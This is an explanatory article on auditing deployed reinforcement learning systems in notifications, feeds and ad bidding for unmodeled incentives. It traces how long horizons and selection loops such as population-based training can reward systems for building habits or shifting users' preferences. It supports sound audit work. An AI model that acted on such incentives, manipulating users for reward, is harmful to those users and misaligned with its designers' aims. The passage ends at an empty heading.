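# Auditing deployed reinforcement learning systems in ads, notifications and feeds for unmodeled incentives

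## Production reinforcement learning and the incentives it can create

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses the results of past actions to learn a rule for choosing the next one. Training aims to maximize the total, over time, of a number called the reward. Large online platforms use the method to decide which notifications to send to a user's phone, which videos or posts to show in a feed, and how to bid for and rank advertisements.

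In ads, notifications and feeds, the reward usually depends on whether people later open a message, keep watching, come back the next day or buy something. A system that can affect those choices may earn more reward by changing people's habits or tastes than by serving the ones they already have. Platforms have published many accounts of how their systems work, in papers, engineering posts, code and official filings. An outsider can use these accounts to work out which kinds of influence a design rewards, including kinds its builders never considered.

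### One notification, two possible actions

When somebody comments on a user's post, Facebook can send a push notification to the user's phone or hold it back. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company gave this decision to a reinforcement learning system for certain types of notification. The *state* is the information the system receives before it decides, here features of the person and of the candidate notification. The *action* is to send or drop the notification. The *reward* counts the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent, which holds down the volume. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps a state to an action.

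To find a policy, the engineers train a neural network on sequences of notification candidates for each person. For any state, the network estimates the total present and future reward from sending the notification and from dropping it. The system sends the notification if the estimate for sending is higher by a large enough margin. A separate controller adjusts the margin so that the new system sends at about the same rate as the old one.

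How much "later" matters depends on the *horizon*, which is how far into the future rewards count when the system values a decision. Designers often set it through a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, give the arithmetic for a similar system at Twitter. A notification earns 1 if the user opens it and 0 otherwise, and the policy should maximize the expected value of

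y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + γ³y₃ + …

where y₀ is the result for the current notification, y₁ the result for the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9, an open ten notifications from now counts for about a third of an open today, and all the weights together add up to 10. With γ = 0.99 they add up to 100.

With γ = 0, only the current notification counts, so the best policy is to send everything, since any notification sent has some chance of being opened. Counting future rewards can reverse the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a user who is not sent the current notification will open later ones worth 1.0 in discounted future reward. The current notification has a 2% chance of being opened. Opening it would raise the user's future opens by 5%, because the user learns that the notifications are worth reading, and ignoring it would lower them by 5%. Sending is then worth 0.02 + (0.02 × 1.05) + (0.98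 × 0.95) = 0.972, compared with 1.0 for holding back, so a policy that counts future rewards would not send it.

Facebook's older system predicted how likely a person was to click or interact, combined the estimates into a weighted score, and filtered out candidates with low scores. Gauci and colleagues replaced it because the score missed both the long-term value of a notification and its incremental effect, which is the difference between sending it and not sending it. For example, a user who was about to open the app anyway can get a high score. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) explain in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a quantity that a predictive model is only trained to predict.

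A contextual bandit is a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. It also chooses actions to earn reward, but it optimizes only the immediate reward, on the assumption that an action doesn't affect the next situation the system will face. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that this assumption is the modeler's choice, not a fact about users. Facebook's platform includes a tool that checks the assumption against data before training. If no feature of the state both responds to the system's actions and helps predict reward, the problem reduces to a bandit and full reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

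That check also matters to an auditor, because a team with good reason to prefer reinforcement learning to a bandit has grounds to think that the system's actions change something that affects later reward. That could be something non-psychological, such as the number of notifications already sent today. But if it is a person's attention, trust or habits, the same effect that justifies using reinforcement learning also gives the system an incentive to influence the person.

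### Learning from logs and testing on users

Platforms are reluctant to try an untrained policy on users, so training usually starts from logs of an older system's decisions. Each entry records the state, the action taken, what followed and, ideally, the old system's probability of choosing that action. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from such logs without trying any actions on users during training. It can go wrong on actions that the old system rarely took, because the learner can assign them wildly unrealistic values. Facebook's engineers reduced this problem by retraining the policy every day on data from the people exposed to it, with some exploratory actions mixed in. Twitter's logs did not record when the system chose not to send a notification, and the existing rules were deterministic, so O'Brien and colleagues had to assume how much of the pattern in users'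 behavior the notifications had caused.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a system and compares the results. Twitter's test ran for 33 days and tracked, among other things, daily active users, the share of notifications that users opened, and "reachability", the number of users who keep push notifications switched on. A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse during a test, whether or not it is in the reward. Tests of a few weeks remain normal even where the goal is long-term engagement. The Pinterest experiments in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), for example, used 1.5% of the home feed's traffic for three to four weeks. A test of that length would largely miss effects on users that take many months to build up.

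*RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on a video platform with 40 million users that compared a reinforcement learning policy with one that values only the next step. Watches of ten seconds or more were 15.81% higher under the reinforcement learning policy. Because the other policy did not look ahead, the difference gives some idea of how much looking ahead within a session can change what people do. The paper also treats the increase as a gain in user satisfaction, but watching for ten seconds does not establish that a user was satisfied.

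### Confirmed deployments

Many papers that advertise a real-world application of reinforcement learning report only simulations or tests on old data. For a survey, Rawat looked for cases with public evidence of what the learner controlled, how it reached production and how the builders measured its effects. The survey lists representative systems in nine domains, including five systems across recommendation, notifications and advertising auctions. The other six domains are dispatching drivers, managing inventory, compressing video, laying out chips, cooling buildings and training language models.

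| System | What the learned part controls | Reported result in live use |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | One of several lists of candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks | Watch time up 0.85% after one change to the training method |
| Taobao, new items | A score that the ranking system mixes with predicted click-through rate | Sales value of new items up 18.03% in a one-week test |
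| Facebook notifications | Send or drop | "Significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions, without a figure |
| Meta ad bidding | The parameters of an existing bidding formula | Performance metric up 0.17% and 0.16% in two tests |
| Alibaba search-ad bidding | One setting of the bidding model, once an hour | Purchase value per unit of cost up 13.01% across 1,000 advertisers |

In every row, only a narrow part of the system is learned, and an older ranker, formula or auction engine does the rest. Rawat puts the typical gain over an established system at one or two percent, which is worthwhile at the scale of the few very large companies that account for almost all the cases. The list is incomplete. It omits Twitter's notification policy, which ran on real users, so a system's absence is little evidence of whether it uses reinforcement learning.

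A system's place on the list also doesn't prove that optimizing for future rewards improved its results. The YouTube engineers did not test their system without discounted future rewards, and Rawat leaves open whether the sequential part of the method contributed anything. Giving a system only a narrow set of actions limits what one decision can do, but send-or-drop choices repeated over months may be enough to teach a person to trust notifications or ignore them.

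Discount factors in these systems should be compared over the same length of time. A reward delayed by one day counts for 0.5 of its value in Taobao's system and about 0.75 in Meta's bidding system. This difference is much smaller than it appears from the stated discount factors, which are 0.5 per day for Taobao and 0.9998 per minute for Meta.

### Unmodeled incentives

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases the reward the system receives during training. An incentive is *unmodeled* if the design document neither describes the behavior as intended nor rules it out.

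The stated purpose of Facebook's notifications is to send people the updates most relevant to them, which should raise activity. But a run of notifications that gets a person used to checking the app, whether or not anything has happened, might also raise activity. The reward counts activity from both sources equally. The penalty on sending limits how many notifications go out, but it does not separate useful notifications from those that build a habit. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their design for Twitter, writing that opening a notification does not guarantee that the user gets any value from it.

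An unmodeled incentive remains even when all the code works as intended, which distinguishes it from a bug. If a logging error recorded dismissed notifications as opened, for example, engineers could correct it without changing the design. An unmodeled incentive also differs from a harm that the designers accepted. Every push notification interrupts someone, but Facebook's engineers penalized each send, so they chose to accept the interruptions that remain.

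Finally, some harms do not increase the system's reward, so training does not tend to favor them. For example, a notification at night may wake the recipient's partner, whose sleep is not part of the reward. But if recipients who wake up tend to open the app, waking them does increase the reward.

Influence is not objectionable in itself. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a collision alarm, which is meant to change how drivers behave. Users who learn that a platform's notifications are worth reading have also changed, and few would object. Manipulation is a stronger charge than having an incentive. Carroll and colleagues characterize it by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They note that an incentive is neither sufficient for manipulation nor strictly necessary, but they expect training incentives to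 account for a significant portion of the manipulative behavior that systems learn in practice.

No recommender can make somebody addicted in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could change a person's behavior gradually. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. This incentive follows from the choice of reward and horizon, even if the designers don't intend it, which is why Gilbert and colleagues locate the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning in how designers specify the task. They propose that builders publish "Reward Reports", which would record those choices so that third parties can audit them.

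### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive can exist without having any effect. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions, and Twitter's experiment illustrates each of them with an incentive its designers wanted, which was to withhold weak notifications now to get more opens later.

An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would raise reward. The incentive to withhold notifications is present if ignoring some makes people more likely to ignore the next ones, and if this loses more opens than sending gains.

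An incentive is *revealed* if training can find it. Training with a discount factor of γ = 0 gives a policy no reason to withhold notifications, because the benefit of withholding lies entirely in the future. Twitter's team also modeled how a run of opened or ignored notifications changes the chance that the user opens the next one, and scaled that effect by κ, the fraction they took to be causal. With κ = 0, the model contains no effect of notifications on later behavior, so the computed policy sends everything, whatever the value of γ. Withholding can become worthwhile when κ is above zero and γ is high enough.

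A behavior is *pursued* if the system does it. Under the same raised daily limit on notifications, the policy with κ = 0.2 sent 5.79% fewer than Twitter's existing rules, while always sending resulted in 24.95% more.

The same test shows why the three need separate evidence. Multiplying the reported changes in notifications sent and in the share opened suggests that, over the 33 days, sending everything produced roughly 6% more opens than the existing rules, while the policy that withheld some notifications produced about 2% more. The policy clearly acted on the incentive in its model of users. It is less clear whether withholding yields more opens, and any payoff may have come only after the test ended.

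Unwanted incentives can go through the same stages. A system rewarded for predicting clicks could improve its score by driving away users who are hard to predict. A learner that never sees its effect on which users stay will not find this strategy. But Krueger and colleagues showed in simulations that an automated process that tunes the learner can reveal such an incentive, even when the reward stays the same. The system may still not pursue a revealed incentive if the strategy is too hard to learn, there is too little data, or another way to earn reward is easier.

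An audit based on documents must establish what the design rewards influencing and how much of that a reader can check. A causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, rewards and other variables with arrows for cause and effect, helps with the first task. For the second, each finding needs a grade: *stated* if the builders say it, *derived* if it follows from what they say, and *undetermined* if it depends on something they have not disclosed. In Facebook's case, the builders state that activity counts toward the reward. From what they say, a reader can derive that a habit of checking the app would raise the reward, provided that notifications can produce such a habit and that the extra activity outweighs the penalties for sending. How strongly the design favors this habit is undetermined, because Gauci and colleagues give neither the weights in the reward nor the discount factor.

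## Rebuilding the decision problem from a paper and testing it on a diagram

Design documents explain how engineers built a system but rarely list what the system could gain by changing its users. To find out, an auditor reconstructs the decision problem: what information the system receives, what it can do, what earns reward and how far ahead rewards count. The auditor then draws the problem as a causal diagram, adds facts about users that the document omits, such as habits and moods, and looks for paths from the system's decision through one of those facts to its reward.

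Facebook's notification system, which Gauci and colleagues first described in November 2018, is a good practice case because the account is short and covers most parts of the problem. Facebook later made Horizon, the platform the system ran on, part of a toolkit called ReAgent. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook's ReAgent is a toolkit for reinforcement learning and reasoning AI*, ReAgent was then personalizing billions of decisions a day, including notifications for Facebook and Instagram. Facebook has since archived ReAgent, and the project's notice, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, points users to a newer library called Pearl. The findings below apply to the 2018 design, not to the notifications Facebook sends today.

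### The audit sheet

The sheet has a row for each part of the problem: state features, actions, reward terms, the weight on each term, horizon, training data, retraining, and hard limits on what the learned policy can do.

Each entry gets one of the three grades: stated, derived or undetermined. Beside a derived entry, the auditor writes the inference so that someone else can check the steps, and beside an undetermined one, the disclosure that would settle it. A row often needs two grades, because builders may mention a penalty without giving its size. It is tempting to fill such a gap with a value from another company's system, but the finding would then no longer rest on the document. (The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed would supply much of the sheet directly.)

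Published code needs the same care. Horizon is open source, and its logs record several metrics for each decision. When training starts, an engineer supplies a weight for each metric, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the metrics and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights. This lets a team try a new reward without rebuilding its data. It also means that the public code establishes how Horizon computes a reward but not which weights Facebook chose for notifications, and the team could have changed them from one training run to the next.

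For the push notification system, the sheet looks like this:

| Entry | What the builders disclose | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| State | Features of the person and of the candidate notification | Stated in outline; the list of features is undetermined |
| Actions | Send or drop | Stated; what happens to a dropped notification is undetermined |
| Reward terms | Interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for sending | Stated; which events count is undetermined |
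| Weights | None | Undetermined |
| Horizon | The policy optimizes "long term value" | Stated that later rewards count; the discount factor is undetermined |
| Training data | Logs of people exposed to the policy, with some exploration | Stated |
| Retraining | Daily, in batches of tens of millions of transitions | Stated |
| Hard limits | A controller keeps the policy's mix of sends and drops close to the old system's | Stated; whether it works person by person is undetermined |

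The meaning of "drop" affects every later step. Facebook shows a broader set of notifications inside the app than it pushes to phones, so a person may still see a dropped notification there. In that case, the system controls whether the person is interrupted, not whether they ever learn the news.

It is easy to read too much into the horizon row. Facebook also used Horizon to notify people who manage pages, and Gauci and colleagues report that the training data for that system covered several weeks. They add that the accumulated discounted rewards helped the model identify administrators who intended to stay active in the long term with the help of notifications. This is good evidence that the team wanted to capture lasting effects, but it does not establish the missing discount factor, even for the page administrators' system, because weeks of data are compatible with a discount factor that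 makes everything after the second day nearly worthless.

The feedback controller adjusts the sending threshold to keep the share of notifications sent near its old level. This implies that the system had little to gain from sending more notifications overall. It could still gain by changing who received them, unless the controller held the rate steady for each person.

Retraining deserves its own row because it feeds the system's effects on people back into its training data. In a live test, Facebook's new policy at first performed as well as the old one, then outperformed it as daily retraining continued. Better value estimates are enough to explain this improvement, but retraining also gives the learner a growing record of how people behave after experiencing its decisions over time.

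### From the sheet to a diagram

In a causal influence diagram, an arrow into the decision means that the system has that information when it decides. The diagram can also include things the system never observes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to improve their fitness. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity. The system cannot measure that directly, so it relies on a step count. Physical activity still belongs in the diagram, with arrows to the step count and to fitness but none to the decision.

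To draw Facebook's system, an auditor starts with the sheet. Arrows run from the features of the person and the candidate to the decision. The decision has arrows to the sending penalty, the person's activity soon afterwards and the state at the next candidate, and the penalty and activity both have arrows to the reward. The auditor then adds the variables that the paper omits and asks, for each one, whether sending or dropping notifications could change it, and whether that change could alter something the reward counts.

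| Variable | Could the decision change it? | Could it change the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of checking the app | Yes, over many notifications | Yes, through later activity |
| Trust that notifications are worth opening | Yes | Yes, through later activity |
| Annoyance that leads a person to turn notifications off | Yes | Yes, by reducing later activity |
| Mood | Possibly, through the news in a notification | Possibly |
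| Political opinions | Possibly, through updates from pages and groups | Possibly, but the case is weak |
| Sleep of the recipient's partner | Yes | No, unless it affects the recipient's activity |
| A public holiday | No | Yes |

Only a variable with a "yes" or "possibly" in both columns can lie on a route from decision to reward. In doubtful cases, drawing the arrow is safer, because leaving it out requires the stronger assumption that there is no direct effect.

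Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the lack of an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose an auditor finds no route through a person's "opinions" but does find one through "the topics that the person responds to". A system that shifts those topics may shift the opinions too.

### The path theorem

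*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for such routes. Under its definition, a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can gain reward by influencing that variable. Carroll and colleagues use this concept to make their informal notion of an incentive precise.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through one variable, such as a person's habit of checking the app. The other copy has all the remaining effects. If changing the first copy alone would change the expected reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the habit.

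In symbols, let D be the decision, s the information available to the system when it decides, and U the total reward. Let X_d be the value that a variable X would take if the decision were d. Let U(X_d) be the total reward if X took that value while the actual decision kept all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given s, if for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d such that

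E[U(X_d) | s] ≠ E[U | s]

where E is the expected value under that policy.

The theorem makes it possible to check for this without any numbers. A diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a reward:

D → … → X → … → U

"Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of numerical relationships that fits the arrows.

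A path is necessary because the two sides of the formula are equal without one. If no path leads from D to X, the decision cannot change X, so X_d is the same as X. If no path leads from X to a reward, changing X has no effect on U.

To prove the other direction, Everitt and colleagues construct a case for any diagram that has a path. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables stay at 0. The best decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If X instead took the value it would have after a decision of 0, the reward would drop to 0, so the incentive exists.

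Their main example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, and the changed opinions affect clicks, so there is a path. The opinions that the user held beforehand also affect clicks, but the recommender cannot change those, and they carry no instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such a system might favor posts that stir strong emotions, if it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. (Their proposed remedy is to reward predicted clicks instead of actual ones.)

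Facebook's system has a path of the same form:

send → habit of checking → activity on later days → reward

The arrow from sending to habit represents an assumption that sending affects people's habits. The paper neither makes this assumption nor rules it out, so the finding is derived, and the auditor states the assumption in it.

The partner's sleep is on no such path, but the system may still disturb it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) covers side effects with a separate concept, the *impact incentive*. It exists if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where a chosen baseline policy would leave it. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the decision has a path to the variable and a path to a reward, even if the variable does not lie between the decision and the reward. Finding no instrumental control incentive on sleep therefore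 does not show that the system does not affect people's sleep.

### Variables that the system does not observe

Under the theorem, a system can have an incentive to change people's habits even if it has no information about those habits. Deleting a measure of habit from the state removes an arrow into the decision but leaves the path from the decision to the reward in place.

What the deletion can do is limit what the system learns. Without any measure of habit, the policy cannot easily single out the people whose habits are easiest to build. It may also fail to connect a notification with its later effects. Facebook's learner was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of an action roughly as the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

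Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

If sending a notification strengthens a habit but the next state, s′, does not reflect the change, the estimated future value is the same whether the system sent the notification or dropped it. The learner therefore gives the notification no credit for visits on later days, however close γ is to 1. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but training does not reveal it.

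It would be hard to hide habit from the learner this completely. The number of days the person opened the app last week would reflect some of the change, and the number of recent notifications might too. Horizon also supports multi-step learning, in which the learner adds up several observed rewards before it relies on an estimate. That would capture some of the later visits even if the state contained no information about habit. The paper does not report which features or which variant the notification system used, so it is unclear whether its training could find the habit strategy.

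### Comparison with Facebook's data tool

Horizon's data tool tests for something close to a path by looking for a state feature that both responds to the system's actions and helps predict reward. It trains a neural network on the logs to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. To measure how much a feature helps predict reward, the tool replaces the feature with its average value and records how much worse the predictions become. To check whether a feature responds to the system, it varies the actions in the data and records how the predicted next state changes.

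The tool's check resembles the theorem's path from decision to variable to reward, but a feature can pass the check by predicting reward without causing it. Suppose the state includes the number of notifications a person received this week. Sending another one raises the number. Having more active friends leads people to receive more notifications and to visit more often, so the number predicts visits. It could pass the check even if one more notification did nothing to bring anybody back. The causal diagram would then contain no path through that number to the reward.

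The tool can also miss real paths. It cannot detect a habit that leaves no trace in the recorded features. Because a single feature has to meet both conditions, it may also overlook a chain in which sending changes one feature, that feature later changes another, and only the last predicts reward. Gauci and colleagues describe the checks as heuristics that will not catch every badly formulated problem.

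The tool estimates how strongly each feature responds to the system's actions, which a diagram cannot do. Gauci and colleagues publish no results from it for notifications and don't confirm that the team ran it on that problem, so the tool's existence doesn't show that Facebook had found a feature of this kind.

### What a path leaves open

If the diagram is right, a missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive, while a path shows only that the incentive is possible. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) calls these outcomes "categorical absence" and "possible presence". Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often the incentive exists when the diagram permits it. The arrows also don't show the size or direction of an effect. For example, habit and annoyance have paths of the same shape, although habit favors sending and annoyance favors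 holding back.

The result depends on the arrows being correct, and data alone may not determine them. Carey gives an example with a decision D and a variable W that always equals D. In one version, the reward is W + D. In the other it is 2D, and W has no effect on it. Every policy produces identical data in both versions, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. Notification logs pose a similar problem. If people visit more on the day after a notification, they may have become used to checking the app, or they may be returning to a conversation that the notification started. Everitt and colleagues point out that many causal relationships follow directly from the design of the system and its objective, which helps with the arrow from activity to reward but not with arrows that represent changes in a person.

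The theorem also covers only one decision, whereas a notification system makes a long series of them. The usual solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, which Everitt and colleagues consider adequate for standard reinforcement learning problems. But the auditor can then no longer tell which notifications the incentive applies to.

The value of influencing something now may depend on what the system does later. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock, where the second digit matters only if the first is right. Similarly, teaching a person to open notifications has no value if the system never sends another one. To check one decision in a series, an auditor can treat all the others as chance events and look for a path. Carey proves that if there is none, that decision has no instrumental control incentive on the variable under any of the four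 multi-decision definitions in the thesis.

The way an auditor draws a system can hide an incentive, as Carey shows using the same type of design as Facebook's. When it makes a decision, a Q-learning system picks the action with the higher estimated value. If the auditor draws that estimate as the reward, the next state becomes a side effect, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. The diagram then shows no incentive to influence the person, even though the system hasn't changed. To avoid this, the auditor should draw the actual rewards used in training, summed over the horizon, and treat the policy as the decision.

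*Discovering Agents* (2022) requires, as a general condition for trusting this kind of analysis, that the rules behind the other variables do not adapt. The diagram built around the estimate fails this condition, because retraining changes the estimate as people's responses change. Facebook's controller also adapts, by moving the threshold in response to the policy's behavior. A diagram that treats the threshold as fixed would suggest that the system could send more notifications by assigning a higher value to every send, but the controller would cancel most of the increase.

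### A habit example with numbers

Once a diagram has shown that a path is possible, rough numbers can help an auditor see what would make it matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system decides each day whether to send one person a notification. It receives a reward of 1 for a visit and loses 0.10 for each notification it sends. Sending raises the chance of a visit today by 0.05. It also strengthens the person's habit of checking the app, which raises the chance of a visit tomorrow by 0.02, and this effect shrinks by a tenth each day after that.

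Compared with dropping the notification, sending is worth

−0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02γ + 0.018γ² + 0.0162γ³ + … = −0.05 + 0.02γ / (1 − 0.9γ)

| Discount factor per day | Value of sending | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | Drop |
| 0.5 | −0.032 | Drop |
| 0.77 | about 0 | Either |
| 0.9 | +0.045 | Send |
| 0.99 | +0.132 | Send |

The person, the reward and the penalty are the same in every row, so the horizon alone reverses the decision. Without the effect of habit, sending would lose 0.05 at any discount factor, and the decision would not depend on the horizon.

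The formal definition gives a slightly different answer from the table. At γ = 0.9 the best decision is to send. If habit took the value it would have after a drop, with everything else unchanged, expected reward would fall by about 0.095, so there is an instrumental control incentive on habit. At γ = 0.5 the best decision is to drop, but a stronger habit would still add about 0.018 to expected reward. The two sides of the formula therefore differ and the definition is met here too, even though building the habit loses more reward than it gains. So an instrumental control incentive does not establish that an incentive is *present*. For an incentive to be present, the behavior must raise reward, which means the gain through the variable must exceed the reward lost in obtaining it.

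The result also depends on how long habits last. If the later effect halved each day instead of shrinking by a tenth, the later visits would be worth at most 0.04 in total, and sending would not be worthwhile at any discount factor. If notifications annoyed the person and lowered tomorrow's chance of a visit by 0.02, with the effect again shrinking by a tenth each day, a longer horizon would make sending less worthwhile. At γ = 0.9, sending would be worth about −0.145.

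A cap on volume, like the one Facebook's controller enforced, changes the calculation. Suppose the system must send exactly one notification, either to the person above or to a second person, for whom a notification raises today's chance of a visit by 0.06 and has no later effect. The sending penalty no longer affects the choice, because the system incurs it either way. At γ = 0, the second person gets the notification. Once γ exceeds about 0.34, the first person does, because the value of the habit outweighs the 0.01 difference in today's effect. So the cap prevents extra notifications, but it also allows habit formation to determine who receives them at a much lower γ than the 0.77 needed without it.

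These discount factors are per day, while Facebook's learner took one step per notification candidate. For a person with ten candidates a day, a discount factor of 0.77 per day corresponds to about 0.97 per candidate.

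## Finding the real horizon, including the tuning around the model

The same discount factor can mean a horizon of hours or months, depending on how long a step lasts. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards still count for much. A rule of thumb is to estimate it as the sum of the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

| Discount factor | One step | Effective horizon |
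|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | A decision, with 20 a day | 5 days |
| 0.99 | A decision, with 2 a day | 50 days |
| 0.99 | A day | 100 days |
| 0.5 | A day (Taobao's new items) | 2 days |
| 0.9998 | A minute (Meta's ad bidding) | About 3.5 days |

When each time step is one decision, the horizon in days varies between users of the same system. It is ten times as long for a user who gets two notification candidates a day as for one who gets 20, so the system gives more weight to rewards many days away for users who get fewer candidates.

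Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100, and a tenth lies beyond step 229. Some designs do have a cutoff, for example because the sum of rewards stops when the session ends. Nothing that happens the next day then counts directly, however close γ is to 1.

### Reaching past the end of the logs

Whether a system trained on one-week logs, such as LinkedIn's for notifications, can learn about effects that last for months depends on how training computes the value of a decision.

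Suppose a regular visitor opens an app every day, each visit earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99 per day. If training adds up the rewards in a one-week log, being a regular visitor is worth at most 6.8. Q-learning instead adds today's reward to the discounted estimate for tomorrow's state. If tomorrow's state is also "regular visitor", the estimate must satisfy Q = 1 + 0.99Q, so Q = 100. The learner can reach that figure from records that each cover a single day. A notification that turns an occasional visitor into a regular one then gets credit for months of visits, even though no log covers that many days.

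For this to work, the state must reflect the change in the person, the logs must include people who have already changed, and training must not treat the end of the log as the end of all reward. The estimate is an extrapolation, and it will be too high if regular visitors lose interest in ways that the state doesn't capture. An auditor needs to know whether the training target includes a value estimate for a later state, because if it does, the horizon can be longer than the period the logs cover.

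### Testing whether a short horizon is enough

Carroll and colleagues argue that long horizons give a recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences, which makes shortening the horizon look like a remedy. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that because people's preferences change slowly, a system with a short horizon would in theory not detect the changes and would not learn to cause them.

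Krueger and colleagues tested the most extreme version of this remedy, learners that optimize only the present step. They placed some of these learners inside an *outer loop*, a process that selects which versions of a learner survive. Their main outer loop was *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and scores them at fixed intervals. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their learned parameters, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

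In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it fixes the first number at zero in the next round, which reduces the error then. A learner that minimizes only its current error should never do this.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

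| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and lowers the next round's reward by 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. A learner with γ = 0 should defect every time. In an audit, cooperation corresponds to giving up reward now to change a user in a way that raises reward later.

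Without an outer loop, the learners almost never failed either test. With population-based training and large populations, they often failed, even though the reward and discount factor were the same. Shorter intervals between selections also made failure more common.

This is partly because an outer loop can optimize over a longer period than the learner inside it. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several steps, the learners again cooperated. They stopped cooperating when the outer loop counted reward from only one step.

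Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, so the cooperation must have another cause. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, which raises its current score. Suppose five cooperators each earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and training copies it over another learner. A round later, the original defector earns −0.5, the lowest score in the group, and training overwrites it next, so defection repeatedly gains for a short time but doesn't take over.

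### Cooperation without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0, no outer loop, and a random move 10% of the time. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, ten failed this way, and the behavior persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

This result is fragile because it required a hand-set start, in which the learner had a made-up memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The learner also had no information about its previous move. If it had, it could have compared the two actions within each row of the table, where defecting is always better. A notification system whose state includes recent sends is less prone to this error.

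Research on pricing algorithms supports the mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyzes pairs of simple Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. When both defect, each quickly learns that defecting gives a low reward, but neither updates its estimate for cooperating, which still dates from a time when the other cooperated. That outdated estimate leads them to cooperate again. The effect disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

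In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) dispute that such cooperation lasts. They prove that, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners without memory end up defecting if they explore for long enough, though this can take an extremely long time when the discount factor is high. In their simulations, cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 greatly reduced cooperation, except where the reward for defecting was only slightly higher.

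Neither paper reran the 2020 tests, and both study two learners instead of one learner playing its past self. Still, given the hand-set start and Xu and Zhao's result, the Q-learning failure is weak evidence that a production system with γ = 0 would invest in changing its users. The failures under population-based training are more relevant to audits because they depend on selection, which every large platform uses in some form.

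### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns to predict which article a user will click, and its predictions determine which article appears at the top. Seeing a type of article at the top always increases that user type's interest in it. User types that like what they see visit more often relative to the others. The network can therefore become more accurate by changing users' interests or which users visit, as well as by learning to predict clicks better.

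The researchers compared 20 learners under population-based training, scored on accuracy every ten steps, with 20 that trained normally, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience change faster and users' interests change faster and further.

More accurate recommenders might change users more regardless of how they are trained, so the useful comparison is between learners with the same accuracy. Learners under population-based training caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The incentive seems to matter only for learners good enough to exploit it, so good behavior from an early or weak version of a system is not a sound reason to dismiss it.

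The simulation cannot show that real recommenders change people, because the researchers built those changes into it. The pattern also depended on starting with an even mix of user types and on that mix being able to change faster than individual users' interests.

### Context swapping

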